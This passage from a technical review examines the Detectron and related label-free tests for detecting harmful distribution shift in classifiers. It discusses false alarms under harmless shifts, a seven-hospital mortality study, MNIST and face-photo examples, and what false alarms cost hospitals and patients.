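Marchant and colleagues reran the Detectron with boosted trees on all five grades of the heart disease data. Their preferred disagreement loss did better than the original at every batch size, so a better loss may raise the Detectron's power when there are more than two classes. These results can't be used to check the 2022 power figures for heart disease, because Ginsberg and colleagues had merged the five grades into two classes.

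*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) also reports high power for the Detectron against harmful shifts in its own experiments. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on the Detectron because the method needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 inputs. This is consistent with the 2022 heart disease results, in which several tests that need less computation had caught up by 100 patients. The rerun by Marchant and colleagues used only heart disease data, so it did not check the 2022 result of 97% on Camelyon17 with ten slides.

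## Alarms under changes that do no harm

The power experiments included only harmful shifts, so they don't show how often a disagreement test raises an alarm when the inputs change but *f* works as well as before. A test for harm should raise alarms on such inputs about as rarely as on inputs from *P*.

To check whether a detector distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones, researchers need at least one shift that lowers accuracy and one that does not, with labels to confirm both. They have to use the same batch size and significance level for each. They also need to test unshifted batches against the same threshold, because the false-alarm rate of a calibrated threshold is rarely exactly 5%.

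The harmless shift should be large enough for an ordinary two-sample test to detect easily. Otherwise, a low alarm rate may only mean that the shift was very small. The most informative comparison would pair a large harmless shift with a small harmful one, because a test that responded only to the size of the change would get both wrong.

If a harmless shift makes disagreement more common, larger batches make false alarms more frequent. Suppose a rival disagrees with *f* on 10% of old slides and 15% of new ones, although *f* is equally accurate on both. At the 5% level, the alarm rate is 17% for batches of 20 new slides and 21% for batches of 50, as in the earlier example of unsure answers, but 68% for batches of 200. An experiment with small batches could therefore make the test look much more tolerant of harmless shifts than it is. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that operators can influence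 the false-alarm rate through the batch size, but they suggest that small batches may trigger alarms more readily because their results are noisy.

An experiment with too few batches can also miss an increase in alarms. If a harmless shift doubles the alarm rate from 5% to 10%, an experiment with 100 batches has only a 55% chance of showing a significant increase.

### The hospital study

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to such an experiment, using the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. Their models use laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after admission, along with diagnoses and details such as age and sex, to predict death within 14 days.

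The harmless case uses a model trained on data from before 2018, with the second half of 2017 set aside for validation. The model was then tracked over the eight half-years from 2018 through 2021. Its performance hardly fell, so alarms in this period count as false. The harmful case is the age experiment, in which a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was tested on mixtures where the share of patients over 85 rose from 0% to 100%. The 0% mixture served as a no-shift control. Both experiments used batches of 200.

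According to Nguyen and colleagues, all methods detected the age shift, and D3M had a low false-alarm rate over time compared with the others. They show each method's alarm rates only in graphs and do not state in the text how large D3M's advantage was or which ordinary tests it beat.

The two shifts also differ greatly in size. The age experiment compares groups that do not overlap in age, whereas patients admitted in 2018 probably resemble those admitted in 2017. A test that responded only to the size of the change could raise an alarm in the first case and not in the second. If some competing tests raised many alarms for the shift over time, that change was detectable, and D3M's tolerance of it would count in its favour. But D3M could also have raised fewer alarms because it is less sensitive to all small changes, including harmful ones.

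Researchers could run a harder test on the same records by training a model on all ages and then giving it only patients aged 18 to 52. An ordinary test for shift would detect this change immediately, but the model would probably make fewer errors, because only 0.82% of these patients die within 14 days. D3M might well raise no alarm, since it responds mainly to lower confidence, and *f* would probably be more confident about young patients.

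Differences in death rates also make it harder to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong about 0.82% of the youngest group and 7.82% of those over 85, an almost tenfold rise in error, even though it uses no patient data. Its error rate would also rise from 3.60% in the second half of 2017 to 4.50% in the first half of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, then fall to 2.95% by the end of 2021. If any rise in error counts as harm, the change in early 2020 was harmful for this model. An experiment therefore needs to state a margin, such as two percentage points, below which a rise in error does not count as harm.

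Keeping only monitors with a false-alarm rate below 10% may also have affected the result. If the significance level was 10%, as in the main text, this rule would exclude about half of correctly calibrated monitors and tend to keep those with high thresholds, which also raise fewer alarms under a harmless shift. If it was 5%, as in the captions of the hospital graphs, the rule would make little difference. An appendix lists the time shift as harmful and the age shift as harmless, evidently by mistake, since the main text and captions consistently give the opposite.

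### Digits and faces

The rotated digits would be a good test of the Detectron, because the network's accuracy at angles outside its training set is already known. But Ginsberg and colleagues do not report running it on these digits.

Such a run would be simple, because the researcher can change the angle in small steps and measure accuracy at each one. If the Detectron responds only to harmful shifts, its alarm rate should stay near 5% for digits rotated by 30 or 50 degrees and rise beyond 85 degrees, where the network begins to fail. If it responds to any shift, the rate should already be high at 30 degrees, ten degrees from the nearest training angle.

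In his thesis, Ginsberg adds an example of a harmless shift that an ordinary test detects easily. He trained a small network on MNIST digits and blacked out a 5-by-5-pixel square in each corner of the test images, about 13% of their area. Accuracy on 10,000 images was 98.48% before the change and 98.09% after it. He used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare only the average brightness of ten original and ten altered images. The test detected the change in 98% of 1,000 repetitions, at a threshold so strict that he gives the significance level as zero.

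Even here, the error rate rose by about a quarter, from 1.52% to 1.91%. Given Ginsberg's standard errors, this difference would be just significant at the 5% level if the two sets of images were independent. The change is harmless in practice, but it would be harmful under a definition that counts every rise in error as harm.

Ginsberg uses the blackened corners to motivate the Detectron, but the power experiments in the thesis use the same three harmful shifts as the earlier paper, so they do not show whether the Detectron would ignore the corners. It might, because the parts of a digit needed to recognise it lie near the centre, and a classifier trained to disagree must still use those parts to stay accurate on the original images. But that classifier could also learn to give a different answer whenever the corners are black, which would not reduce its accuracy on the original images, where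 the corners are never black. An experiment would be needed to find out which of the two a short training run produces.

In their ethics statement, Ginsberg and colleagues mention a test on photographs of faces. The deployed model had learned only from light-skinned celebrities, and the Detectron quickly raised an alarm for people who were not light-skinned. They do not state the model's task, the number of photographs, the alarm rate or the model's accuracy on either group. The alarm was a useful warning against deploying the model for the second group if it made more mistakes on them. If it was equally accurate on both groups, the alarm was false, and acting on it would have denied these people a working system because of how they look.

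### Other ways to separate harm from change

Ordinary two-sample tests detect a shift but don't determine whether it is harmful, which takes a second step. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton found that black box shift detection reliably identifies several simulated image shifts, such as crops and rotations, with about 200 images, according to Ginsberg and colleagues. But a detected shift could still be harmless, as the slanted sixes in MNIST were, so the operator also needs Rabanser and colleagues' check, which measures errors directly using a few expert labels. A disagreement test instead infers the risk of errors from how much other classifiers can learn to disagree with the model.

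Another approach, from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), is to calculate how much each input variable contributes to a model's predictions and test whether these contributions differ between the training data and the new inputs. If a tumour model ignores scanner contrast, contrast contributes nothing before or after a change of scanner, so a change in contrast alone should not raise the alarm rate.

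Mougan Navarro reports that this method is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than tests based on distribution shift are. However, a model's behaviour can change without the model losing accuracy. If a hospital starts to admit younger patients, age will contribute differently to the mortality predictions, even if the predictions are as accurate as before. He acknowledges that it is often impossible to calculate a model's performance without labels.

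### What false alarms cost a hospital

The burden of a false alarm depends on what the hospital does in response. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the hospital log alarms for periodic review by data stewards or a committee responsible for its models. The reviewers could order a closer audit, retrain the model or let a replacement run in the background without affecting care. These steps take staff time, and frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop taking alarms seriously.

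The alarm rate under harmless shifts can matter much more than the 5% rate without shift. Suppose 100 hospitals adopt a model. A shift in the inputs lowers its accuracy at ten of them, a harmless shift occurs at 60, and the other 30 have no shift. Each hospital runs the test once, and it raises an alarm for 90% of harmful shifts and 5% of unshifted batches. If it also raises an alarm for 5% of harmless shifts, there are about 14 alarms, and nine are correct. If it raises an alarm for 68% of harmless shifts, as in the example with 200 slides, there are about 51 alarms, and still only nine are correct, which is fewer than one in five.

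False alarms from a harmless shift also tend to recur. A hospital that tests one unshifted batch a week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. It can nearly eliminate them by acting only after two alarms in a row, since two independent batches both raise an alarm by chance only once in 400 pairs. But a harmless shift caused by a new scanner affects every batch. At an alarm rate of 68%, the hospital would have about 35 false alarms a year, and both batches would raise an alarm in 46% of pairs.

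The hospital can use labels to end such a series of alarms. Once a sample of confirmed diagnoses shows that *f* is still accurate, the hospital can recalibrate the test with slides from the new scanner, so that later alarms indicate a further change. It has to check the diagnoses first because recalibration would hide a loss of accuracy. The new calibration set also has to be large enough to avoid the problem of repeated samples from a small pool.

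For the mortality model, a hospital learns each patient's label after 14 days, which limits how much time an early alarm can save. In the second half of 2018, the seven hospitals contributed 18,469 patients, an average of about 100 a week each. A single hospital would need about two weeks to fill a batch of 200, and by then it would already know the first patients' outcomes. But only about eight of the 200 would die, so the batch's outcomes would give a poor estimate of how well the model identifies patients at risk. An unlabelled test could still help during the following weeks, while the hospital collects more outcomes.

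Withdrawing the model is the most harmful response to a false alarm, and much of the harm falls on patients. Ginsberg and colleagues describe a model trained at hospital A that passes the test at hospitals B and C but not at D, whose patients may then receive worse care without the tool. If the model would have worked at D, the test has put those patients at a disadvantage. This risk is greatest for groups that are rare in the training data, since their inputs are the most likely to look unfamiliar. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore warn developers not to use the Detectron as an excuse for failing to collect more diverse data.
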